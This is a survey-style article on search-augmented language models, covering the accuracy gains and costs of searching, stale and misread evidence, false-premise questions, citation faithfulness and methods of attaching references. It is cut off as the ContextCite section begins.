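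Part of the drop may have come from agents refusing to give names they couldn't support, as a careful researcher would. The closed-book prompt required a guess, while the standard prompt for search agents called for evidence checked across several sources, and a grader marked a missing answer the same as a wrong one. The decoys also make this a harsher test than ordinary searching. The result is good evidence that a failed search can override a correct memory, but the 20-point gap doesn't measure the size of that effect in daily use.

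The third experiment traced where the agents' search terms came from. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page, and the share rose above 60% in the later rounds. In the school example, an agent might think of a likely name, search for it with "graduation 2003", and see whether the results fit. One or two searches are enough if the guess is right, but otherwise the agent often just rewords the query.

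To test searching without this head start, the researchers had people write 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the set was built. The facts came from records of minor films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes, software flaws and local news, excluding anything that had made headlines around the world. One question asks for the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool, and one of the clues is how its severity score compares with that of a flaw disclosed in 2026. Separate checkers confirmed that each question had only one answer and that it could not be found in older pages.

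Closed-book accuracy fell below 2% for every model. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The average drop was about 29 points, but it varied a good deal:

| Model, with search | BrowseComp | New questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
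| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of all 11 models, but it overtook GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.5 on new questions, where none of them could rely on memory. The general drop in scores is unlikely to be due to harder questions, because people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. However, all the agents used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than old ones.

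Using a search engine to confirm a guess is still useful. It raised MiniMax's score from 44.5% to 73%. But a score earned this way is weak evidence of how well an agent will handle something it has never read about, which is when people most need it to search. The below-2% figure will also become outdated once later models have trained on pages from early 2026 and can guess some of these answers. A fair test will then need newer questions.

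### Whether the model decides to search

Most chatbots choose whether to search, so the benefit of searching depends on that choice. Alongside their news questions, Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked 200 general ones, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Without search, all five models answered between 98.5% and 99.5% correctly, so search could barely improve their accuracy.

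GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose well when to search, doing so on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Their accuracy on the news questions rose to 83%, from 37% and 24% respectively. Some of the news questions they still missed had no findable answer, because the question referred to "the article" without naming it or the answer key was wrong.

Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, but when it did, it was right 38 times out of 39. On 90 of the others, it answered that it didn't have enough information, although a search would probably have supplied it. Its accuracy with search available was 42%, barely above the 39% without it.

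The models searched more often when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of these questions and 82% of the others, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. The questions differed in other ways too, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but adding a date is easy. The risk of an outdated answer is greatest when nothing in the question suggests that the answer has changed, as in "Who is the President of Peru?"

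These results are for products from late 2025, each using its own company's search tool. Most of the models were told to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini did not get this instruction because of a programming error. The records of when Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku searched were too unreliable to use.

Models also search when no search could help. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" is about the future, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" rests on a false premise, and "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. A model should abstain from answering such questions or ask what the user means.

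Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, search raised accuracy on the answerable half of the questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, the share of proper abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped by about 2.5 points on average, so search seems to reduce proper abstention only slightly for most models.

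The increase in cost was more general. Xie and colleagues measured it by converting everything into generated tokens:

cost per correct response = Σ (generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct responses

The total cost covers all the questions, and a proper abstention counts as correct. The weights reflect typical prices, so one search costs as much as 500 generated tokens, and the retrieved text adds to the input cost. With search, the average cost per correct response doubled, from 382 to 765. Search improved results on one half of the questions but worsened them on the other, so the overall share of correct responses rose by only about three points. Ordinary users ask far fewer unanswerable questions than this set contains, so they would get more correct responses for the same money.

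When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, most of the improvement came with the first search, and accuracy levelled off after about seven. The cost kept rising, and the model abstained less and less often when it should have. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response but left overall accuracy at about 60%.

### Looking things up and working things out

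A study of shipping rules shows how much the benefit of searching depends on the task, even within one subject. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested three small commercial models on the rules for carrying dangerous goods by sea, with search on and off, in April and May 2026. Some questions were lookups in a table of more than 3,000 substances, such as finding the official shipping name of UN0004, which is ammonium picrate. Others were multiple-choice exam questions from a training course for people in the trade.

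| Task | Model | Search off | Search on | Cost with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% | 45 times |
| Lookup | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% | 87.8% | about the same |
| Lookup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 69.3% | 538 times |
| Exam | GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55 times |
| Exam | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.9% | 72.2% | 7 times |
| Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 51.0% | 194 times |

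On lookup questions, search raised scores by 25 points on average and brought a small model close to the 89.6% that the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached from memory. On exam questions, the average change was zero. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 Mini most on the exam, where search had not helped it. Without search, switching to the highest reasoning setting raised its exam score from 53.6% to 76.1%. The same change raised its lookup score only from 32.2% to 46.4%, far below its score with search. This makes sense, because a model can't work out by reasoning a stowage code that it never stored. Exam questions often require combining rules that the model has already learned, and a page of search results doesn't combine them for it.

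The tests in *LiveBrowseComp* support the same conclusion. Tools raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, by only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6.

Search should add even less to a request to shorten an email or turn notes into a paragraph, since the user has already supplied the text. If the draft needs a current price or a date that isn't in the notes, that one fact is worth searching for.

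Reasoning takes time as well as money. Thomas and colleagues needed 36 minutes to put 1,000 questions to GPT-5.5 with reasoning off (about 2 seconds each) and almost nine hours at the high setting (about 32 seconds each). They don't give times for search, but an agent's search delays add up because each query may depend on what the last one found. The agents in LiveBrowseComp could take up to 250 steps on one question.

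### When a search is worth its cost

These costs and gains fit into a simple rule. Search when

(A_search − A_memory) × V > C

A_search is the model's accuracy with search, and A_memory is its accuracy without it. V is the value of avoiding one error, and C is the extra cost of searching, including the user's waiting time. The break-even point is C divided by the gain in accuracy, and it is the smallest V that justifies a search.

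In the dangerous-goods study, 1,000 questions without search or extra reasoning cost $0.14 with GPT-5.4 Mini, $0.04 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $0.70 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On lookups, search raises GPT-5.4 Mini's cost 45-fold to $6.30, which adds $6.16 per 1,000 questions, or about 0.6 cents each. It also prevents an average of 0.497 errors per question, so search is worth paying for if an error costs more than roughly 1.2 cents (0.6 ÷ 0.497).

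| Task | Model | Gain in accuracy | Added cost per 1,000 questions | Break-even value of avoiding an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | GPT-5.4 Mini | 49.7 points | $6.16 | 1.2 cents |
| Lookup | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.9 points | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Lookup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 points | $376 | $6.71 |
| Exam | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.3 points | $0.24 | 0.4 cents |
| Exam | GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.4 points | $7.56 | none |
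| Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.9 points | $135 | none |

These are estimates, because they use base prices averaged over the whole benchmark rather than for each task, and they leave out waiting time. The differences are large enough to hold despite this. If a clerk needs $2 worth of time to correct a wrong shipping name, searching is worth the money for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini but not for Claude. If the mistake delays a container and costs hundreds of dollars, searching is worth the money for all three. In the two cases marked "none", search lowered the score, so no value of V would justify it.

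The rule compares results within one model, but a buyer can also switch models. Gemini with search scored highest of the three on lookups and cost the least, but it still got about one in eight wrong. An error in this trade can start a fire at sea, so Thomas and colleagues advise checking every answer against the official code or a certified system.

Under the rule, memory is usually the better choice for familiar facts. GPT-5 mini answered 99% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's general questions from memory, so searching could raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point. At 0.6 cents a search, searching would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 60 cents. On the news questions, where searching raised accuracy by 46 points, it would be worthwhile if an error cost more than 1.3 cents. Nobody knows in advance how accurate the model will be on an individual question, with or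 without search, so in practice the choice rests on averages for similar questions.

As it stands, the rule counts an abstention as an error, though a wrong answer usually does more harm than no answer. To allow for this, give a correct answer a benefit b and a wrong answer a harm h, and count an abstention as zero. Search is then worthwhile when

b × (rise in correct answers) + h × (fall in wrong answers) > C

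With search on, GPT-5 mini's correct answers to the news questions rose by 46 points, and its wrong answers fell from about 14% to 3.5%. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, more than two thirds of the benefit comes from the fall in wrong answers, which a score based only on correct answers would leave out.

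## How models misuse the evidence they find

A model can search and still give an answer that the search should have corrected. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive on 1 March.

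Errors like this can start with the query, the search results, the choice to open a page, the reading of that page, or a conflict between the page and the model's memory.

### The query

Luna searched PayPal's site for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". A query containing the old name favours pages that mention it, including pages from before the change. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* often searched for their own guesses in the same way, but here the guess came from the user.

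*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how badly a false assumption in a question can mislead a chatbot. The researchers took real BBC stories and changed one detail in each. One question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who was in the group of six survivors. The most tempting option, a group of friends and mountain guides, described the nine people who had died. The models could also choose "Insufficient information to answer", which the researchers counted as correct.

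| Model | Correct on false-premise questions | False premises detected |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

These models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude and Gemini usually noticed the problem in their reasoning but often still picked a wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok did better because its search often found the correct facts even when it missed the false premise. Grok may also have abstained because it found nothing that matched the question. The test used only 100 English questions per model, all written to mislead, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users run into this problem.

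### The search results

The false-premise test was part of a larger audit. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Six chatbots answered them with their own search tools. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

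Search accounted for much of this accuracy. On the US and Canadian questions, the models scored 51% to 61% without search and 89% to 97% with it. The answer options also helped. In a one-day check, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% without them.

Every model did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. The models could read and write Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages instead of Hindi reporting. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant crews. The BBC Hindi article gave the share as 7%, but the model answered 10% after finding an English industry site that gave 10% to 12%.

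The English site supported that answer, so checking the citation would not have caught the mismatch. The two figures may also measure slightly different things, and the audit marked answers against the BBC article alone. Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local news, which the models found harder in every language. All the searches also came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared questions on the same topic.

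### The choice to open a page

To study what happens after a search succeeds, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of their models' developers had reported. The facts included athletes' transfers, deaths, company revenues, changes of senior officers, new clauses in US drug labels and new classifications of chemicals. Because each fact had an old value and a current one, the researchers could tell outdated answers from other errors.

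Luna first answered with OpenAI's own web search. For each of 223 facts, the researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten search results. One result always led to a page with the current answer, which the researchers added for the 62 facts where the search engine had left it out.

| Model | Correct on open questions, excluding abstentions | Searches with no page opened | Answers contradicted by a cited page |
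|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, OpenAI's search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| Luna, fixed results | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

The last two columns cover every type of prompt in the study, including requests to check a claim or find a citation for it. Across the fixed-results tests, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were stale, compared with 1.7% when the model opened a page without citing it and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

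Player transfers caused most of the problems. Among the open models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about sport were stale, compared with 2.1% when the model cited an opened page. For 72% of the sports facts, at least one snippet named the player's current club, but for 70% at least one named the old club. A model that read only the snippets often had to choose between two clubs with little to indicate which was current.

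These rates don't prove that opening a page prevents errors, because the models chose when to open one. The least accurate model, qwen3-8b, also opened pages least often, so some of the gap between 6.4% and 1.3% may reflect weaker models relying more on snippets. Opening pages didn't guarantee accuracy either, since gpt-oss-120b nearly always opened one and did about as well on open questions as gemma-4-31b, which usually didn't.

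A reader who opened the cited page would have caught many of the stale answers. When a question asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 stale answers and 6 of 694 current ones. Walters and colleagues call these citations unfaithful, but they measure whether the page supports the answer, not whether it influenced the answer. The PayPal answer would have been harder to catch, because the cited article was out of date too.

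### Reading the page

In a more direct test, the researchers removed the choice. They gave three models 50 outdated claims about footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs, and asked whether each claim was accurate. The table shows how many times a model wrongly accepted the old club.

| Model | No evidence | Search results to choose from | Player's current page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
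| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures with search results, and it made no errors when given the page. This is much better evidence that not reading pages causes stale answers. Qwen gained less from being given the page, so having the page isn't enough for a weak model. Qwen also accepted far more old claims with search results than with no evidence. A snippet naming the old club may have led it to approve a claim it would otherwise have rejected or declined to verify.

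*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) also found that giving a small research agent more of each source's text helps. The share of its cited claims that the sources supported rose from 45% to 58%, and from 37% to 58% when the researchers supplied the right sources. The amount of text therefore mattered more than whether the agent had the right source.

Long pages create another difficulty because they push the question far back in the model's input. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed checks, in which the model had to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts, and repeated the full prompt after every page the model opened. This fixed only 41 of the failures (26%), but the change is easy to add to a search tool.

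### When the page contradicts the old answer

Models still make some errors when the right page is in the prompt. To look for a cause, Walters and colleagues examined how the likelihood of different answers changed from layer to layer. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces scores for the next word. Researchers can also convert the numbers inside earlier layers into word scores, to estimate which answer the model is closest to producing at each stage.

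The prompt contained four facts about a player, including his old club, and a question about where he plays now. A second version added his current Wikipedia page. For Anthony Gordon, the club in the list was Newcastle United and the club on the page was Barcelona. In qwen3-8b, near the last layer, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0, and the model answered "Barcelona". Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered "Newcastle".

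In qwen3-8b's 13 failures, the new club typically moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers, then fell behind again in the last few. The 34 failures of gpt-oss-20b followed the same pattern. In gemma-4-31b's nine failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. When the final answer was wrong, the page still raised the new club's score in all three models, but it lowered the old club's score much less than when the answer was right.

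The page therefore had some effect inside the model, but not enough to change the answer. It is not known why the old club recovered. Testing a cause would have required altering the numbers in particular layers and checking whether the answer changed, which the researchers did not do. The old club also appeared in the prompt, so the page contradicted a written statement as well as the model's memory.

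A model is sometimes right to trust its memory over a page. In the news audit, 8.2% of errors came from models that overrode the evidence they had found (21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro). But one BBC article gave a rounded length of 2,500 miles for the border between India and Bangladesh, and the audit marked a model wrong if it chose the more exact 4,096 kilometres.

### Rerunning a model on the right evidence

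A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the search or the reading failed. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, developed a method called TREK to tell these failures apart. They chose 144 questions from three existing sets, all about facts that typically change over days or weeks. Of these, 64 came from the hardest set, SealQA, whose creators had rewritten each question until leading models consistently failed.

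Search helped all 13 models they tested. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% from memory and 70.1% with OpenAI's search, but only 43.1% with Anthropic's, 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B, which had far fewer correct answers from memory to lose, improved with every tool.

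Hu and colleagues then examined the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models, in three steps:

1. They checked whether the search had returned the pages that contain the answer, or others with the same facts. If it hadn't, a language model judged whether the queries had been reasonable. This separated bad queries from failed retrieval.
2. They reran the model with only the right pages. If it still failed, they classed the error as one of interpretation.
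3. If it succeeded, they ran it again with the right pages mixed in among the pages from the original search. If it now failed, they classed the error as distraction.

A single failure could be labeled as both a search problem and a reading problem. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of failures involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved one with the query or the search. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main problem, so Hu and colleagues concluded that reasoning after retrieval is now the main bottleneck for the best models.

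The published percentages and significance tests imply that this conclusion rests on only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The benchmark had marked 94 of the two models' answers wrong, but more than half were excluded before this comparison. In some of the excluded cases, the answer key was wrong, usually because it was out of date. The accuracy scores above still use the old keys, so they somewhat understate how well the models did.

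The method also counts a reading failure when the original search missed the right page and the model fails again even after the researchers add that page. This helps developers find the next problem they would face, but it doesn't mean that distraction caused the original error.

### Which documents distract a model

Hu and colleagues also built fixed collections of documents, so that every model read the same material. One question concerns the record for Album of the Year wins. An outdated page says that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four. A newer page correctly says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, but the question isn't limited to artists. A fabricated page gives the record to John Hanes, with six. Other pages repeat old claims under a new date.

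| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Right pages and outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Also pages that answer a similar question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Also redated and fabricated pages, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

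The number of distracting pages was similar in each case, so their content mattered more than their quantity. Outdated pages did the least damage, probably because a model can often find the answer by choosing the newest page. This fails when the newest page answers a different question or has the wrong date.

The models relied heavily on where a page seemed to come from. The fabricated pages had addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", and swapping these with the genuine pages' addresses lowered accuracy by 23.6 percentage points. Careful readers also rely on dates and sources, but anyone who can fake these can exploit that reliance.

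Asking a model to judge the documents before answering helped when some were fake. In a separate first step, GPT-5.4-mini picked the pages it judged relevant and reliable, then answered from those alone. Its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when it could see the web addresses, and from 34.0% to 43.1% when it couldn't. When the only distractors were outdated pages, the extra step lowered accuracy slightly, from 64.6% to 62.5%.

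### Why the news audit blames search

Suzgun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where models fail. Of 1,497 errors in the news audit, they attributed 38.8% to searches that found nothing adequate, 32.7% to models using a related source with different details, and only 3.3% to models misreading the correct source.

Differences between the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. A news question asked for one detail from an article published that day, such as the city that would host the next round of peace talks, so a model that found a report with that detail had little left to work out. The TREK questions often required several facts, and older versions of those facts were still online, so a search could return everything the model needed along with several plausible wrong answers.

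The two studies also sorted errors differently. The audit gave each error one label, chosen by a vote of three language models, which were unanimous only 54.5% of the time. It did not rerun the chatbots with the right article. If a model answered from an English report with the wrong figure, the audit would label the error a substituted source and count it as a retrieval problem. TREK would count the same error as a distraction if the right article was also among the results, or as a search failure, and possibly a distraction as well, if the article was missing. Almost a third of the audit's errors are labelled as substituted sources.

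The models also differed. GPT-4o mini produced over 40% of the audit's errors, while TREK diagnosed only the two models that did best on its questions. Some chatbots may also have had trouble reaching BBC articles, because the BBC restricts automated access. The audit accepted the same fact from any source, but that fact might not have appeared elsewhere within a few hours.

The audit is better evidence about simple questions on recent news, where the main difficulty is finding the right report. TREK's reruns better show how a particular failure happened, but they cover only 44 failures on unusually hard questions, so they can't establish what limits search-augmented models in general. Developers can apply the same reruns to their own product's errors. If the model succeeds once it has the right page, the search needs improving, but a better search engine may not help much if the model fails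 only when other pages are present.

### Testing whether a citation is faithful

Even a correct and supported citation may be post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ for this by planting a few words of its answers in other documents. The highest of their three rates was 57%, and the rate for documents that the model had already cited for a different statement was 55%.

The experiment was narrow, so other systems may behave differently. All the questions came from one set, and most of the copied phrases were only two to four tokens long. The prompt also had Command R+ write its answer first without citations and then again with them, which may make it easier to attach a source to an answer it has already written.

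Khan and Bhuyan later showed why such tests need a control. In one version, they copied words from one sentence of the model's answer into a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The new answers cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, the model cited it 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited, so the high figure doesn't measure post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the rate was between 11% and 20%.

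Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a citation may move to the altered passage for an innocent reason. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage now contains the words of the answer, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) proposes a more direct test of where an answer came from. The researchers replace the key fact with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, then run the question again. If the passages now say that the capital of Germany is Hamburg and the model answers "Hamburg", it used them. If it still answers "Berlin", the researchers count the answer as coming from memory. They discard replies that give both or neither, and exclude questions that already contain the fact. Some systems use a similar method to choose citations, removing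 a source to see whether the answer changes.

This test has its own weakness. A model that relied on the original passage might reject the altered one because it is obviously false. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model can resist the altered passage, but not necessarily that it ignored the original.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. The model received each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to add a citation. This method tests cause and effect, unlike the layer-by-layer readings of old and new clubs.

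The decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that the model can produce an answer and decide to cite a source through partly separate processes. However, the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda but doesn't name its capital.

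### When the claim is already correct and supported

If a claim is true and its source supports it, there is a good case that how the model reached the answer doesn't matter. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it hasn't misled anyone. Support is also easier to test than faithfulness, so a developer with limited time may do better to work on support.

Wallat and colleagues argue that in fields such as law and medicine, it isn't enough for a cited document to support the answer. The documents can be so complex that readers can't easily judge whether they support it, so readers rely on the model to have used them properly. A citation added after the answer is written gives false assurance that it did.

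Both arguments hold, but for different readers. A post-rationalised citation does no harm to someone who needs one fact and checks the source. It matters more to someone who relies on many answers without checking them, because the same process can fail when the facts change. In January 2026, a model could have correctly named Alex Chriss from memory as PayPal's chief executive, then found an article that confirmed it. By August, the same process would wrongly give the same name, perhaps with the same article.

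## Ways to attach references to generated text

A reference number usually comes at the end of a sentence, but one sentence can combine claims from several sources with parts that no source could support. Suppose a system had written this in December 2018:

> Martín Vizcarra, a former governor of Moquegua, became president of Peru in March 2018, before his predecessor had served half of a five-year term. The articles found don't show whether he will run in 2021.

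| Part of the sentence | What could support it |
|---|---|
| Vizcarra is a former governor of Moquegua | A biography |
| He became president in March 2018 | A news report of his swearing-in |
| A presidential term lasts five years | The constitution, though many writers would treat this as common knowledge |
| Kuczynski had served less than half of his term | Probably no single page, but it follows from the length of the term and the dates he took office and left |
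| None of the articles found mentions 2021 | No article, only a record of the search |

A link to the news report would support one of the five parts. Putting each number right after its claim, or writing shorter sentences, is clearer than listing every source at the end, which would leave the reader to match sources to claims. For the inference, the system can cite the dates and show the calculation, about 20 months out of 60. For the last part, it can only list what it searched for and which articles it read.

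Some sentences need no source, but software can't easily tell which. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) exempted introductions, transitions and summaries, but needed a language model to recognise them. Sources for obvious facts can also be hard to find. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) found that a search for evidence that video games require electricity tends to return articles on related but different subjects.

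### Citing while writing

In the most common method, the model writes its answer and its citations together:

1. Software splits the documents into passages and numbers them.
2. The model receives the numbered passages, the question, and an instruction or example that shows how to cite.
3. The model writes a statement, then the numbers of one or more passages. It picks each number as it picks any other token.
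4. Software turns the numbers into links.

Even here the statement comes before its citation, so the citation can still be post-rationalised.

Citation numbers are also only weakly tied to their sources, because a model is trained on millions of texts in which a bracketed 3 refers to something different each time. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives each marker a meaning by replacing its internal representation with the average representation of the words in the cited document. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether a citation should come next, and the model then selects the document whose average fits best. On ALCE, a standard set of tests for cited answers, this improved citation quality by 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% on average over the best earlier method.

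Having to cite can make answers worse. Zhang and colleagues had models answer questions about long documents, with and without citations in their answers, and used GPT-4o to grade them. GPT-4o's score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite, but Claude 3 Sonnet's barely changed, from 78.3 to 77.6. They attribute the decline to a citation format that was rare in the models' training. Newer models have probably been trained on it more.

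### Drafting first and then finding sources

A system can avoid that cost by finishing the answer before it looks for sources. RARR, which Gao and colleagues built mostly at Google in 2022, is the best-known early example, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) still used it as a point of comparison. One of its sample texts claims that a sleeper's breathing switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. RARR handles such a draft as follows:

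1. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the draft, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?"
2. Google Search returns five pages for each question, and a ranking program picks the most relevant extract of about four sentences.
3. The language model checks whether the draft and the extract give the same answer. Here the extract gives about two hours.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the draft and changes as little as possible. Software rejects very large edits.
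5. The system lists up to five extracts that together cover as many of the questions as possible.

Human raters judged whether the extracts fully supported each sentence. For answers to factual questions by PaLM, a Google model of the time, editing raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the edited texts kept their original meaning. A rival editing system reached 48.3%, but it often cut the text down to one sentence, and only 16% of its edited texts kept their original meaning.

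The wording of the search affected which article it found. One draft said that California, not Georgia, produces the most peaches. When Gao and colleagues used that sentence as the query, they found an article that agreed with it. When they used the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article, which said that South Carolina had overtaken California. Luna's query about PayPal's chief executive had the same flaw as the first search.

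Some of RARR's edits introduced errors. It changed the network that first showed a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV, because it had found a page about reruns. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. It also tended to keep claims it found no evidence for, so a reader could wrongly assume that the listed sources supported the whole text.

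### Selecting quotations first

A system can also choose its evidence before it writes. It marks useful extracts in the documents, groups those that belong together, and writes one sentence from each group, citing the extracts it used. WebGPT worked partly like this, while GopherCite wrote its answer before choosing the evidence. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a later version by Slobodkin and colleagues, whose title sums up the method as "Attribute first, then generate".

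Software should copy quotations directly from the source, because a model that retypes a passage may change it. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with naming this method "Deterministic Quoting". But an exact quotation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as GopherCite showed.

Choosing the evidence early also limits what the answer can contain. Zhang and colleagues used one model, GLM-4, to compare several orders of choosing evidence and writing the answer. Their test of early selection only roughly matches a model choosing its own quotations, because a search program used the question to pick about 40 sentences. Citation F1 combines citation recall and citation precision into one score out of 100. The last column compares the answer's correctness with that of GLM-4's answers without citations.

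| What GLM-4 did | Citation F1 | Correctness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole document, then wrote and cited together | 65.4 | 95% |
| Read only the selected sentences, then wrote and cited together | 79.1 | 79% |
| Wrote from the whole document, then searched all of it for support | 57.3 | 100% |
| Wrote from the whole document, then searched passages that matched the answer | 65.8 | 100% |

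Selecting sentences first gave the best citations but the worst answers. Summaries of government reports lost the most, keeping only 44% of their correctness, presumably because 40 sentences can't cover a whole report. The selected sentences are more likely to be enough for a question with one short answer.

### Measuring which text changed the output

None of these methods establishes that the cited text influenced the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measured influence directly, by removing parts of the input and recording how the probability of the answer changed:

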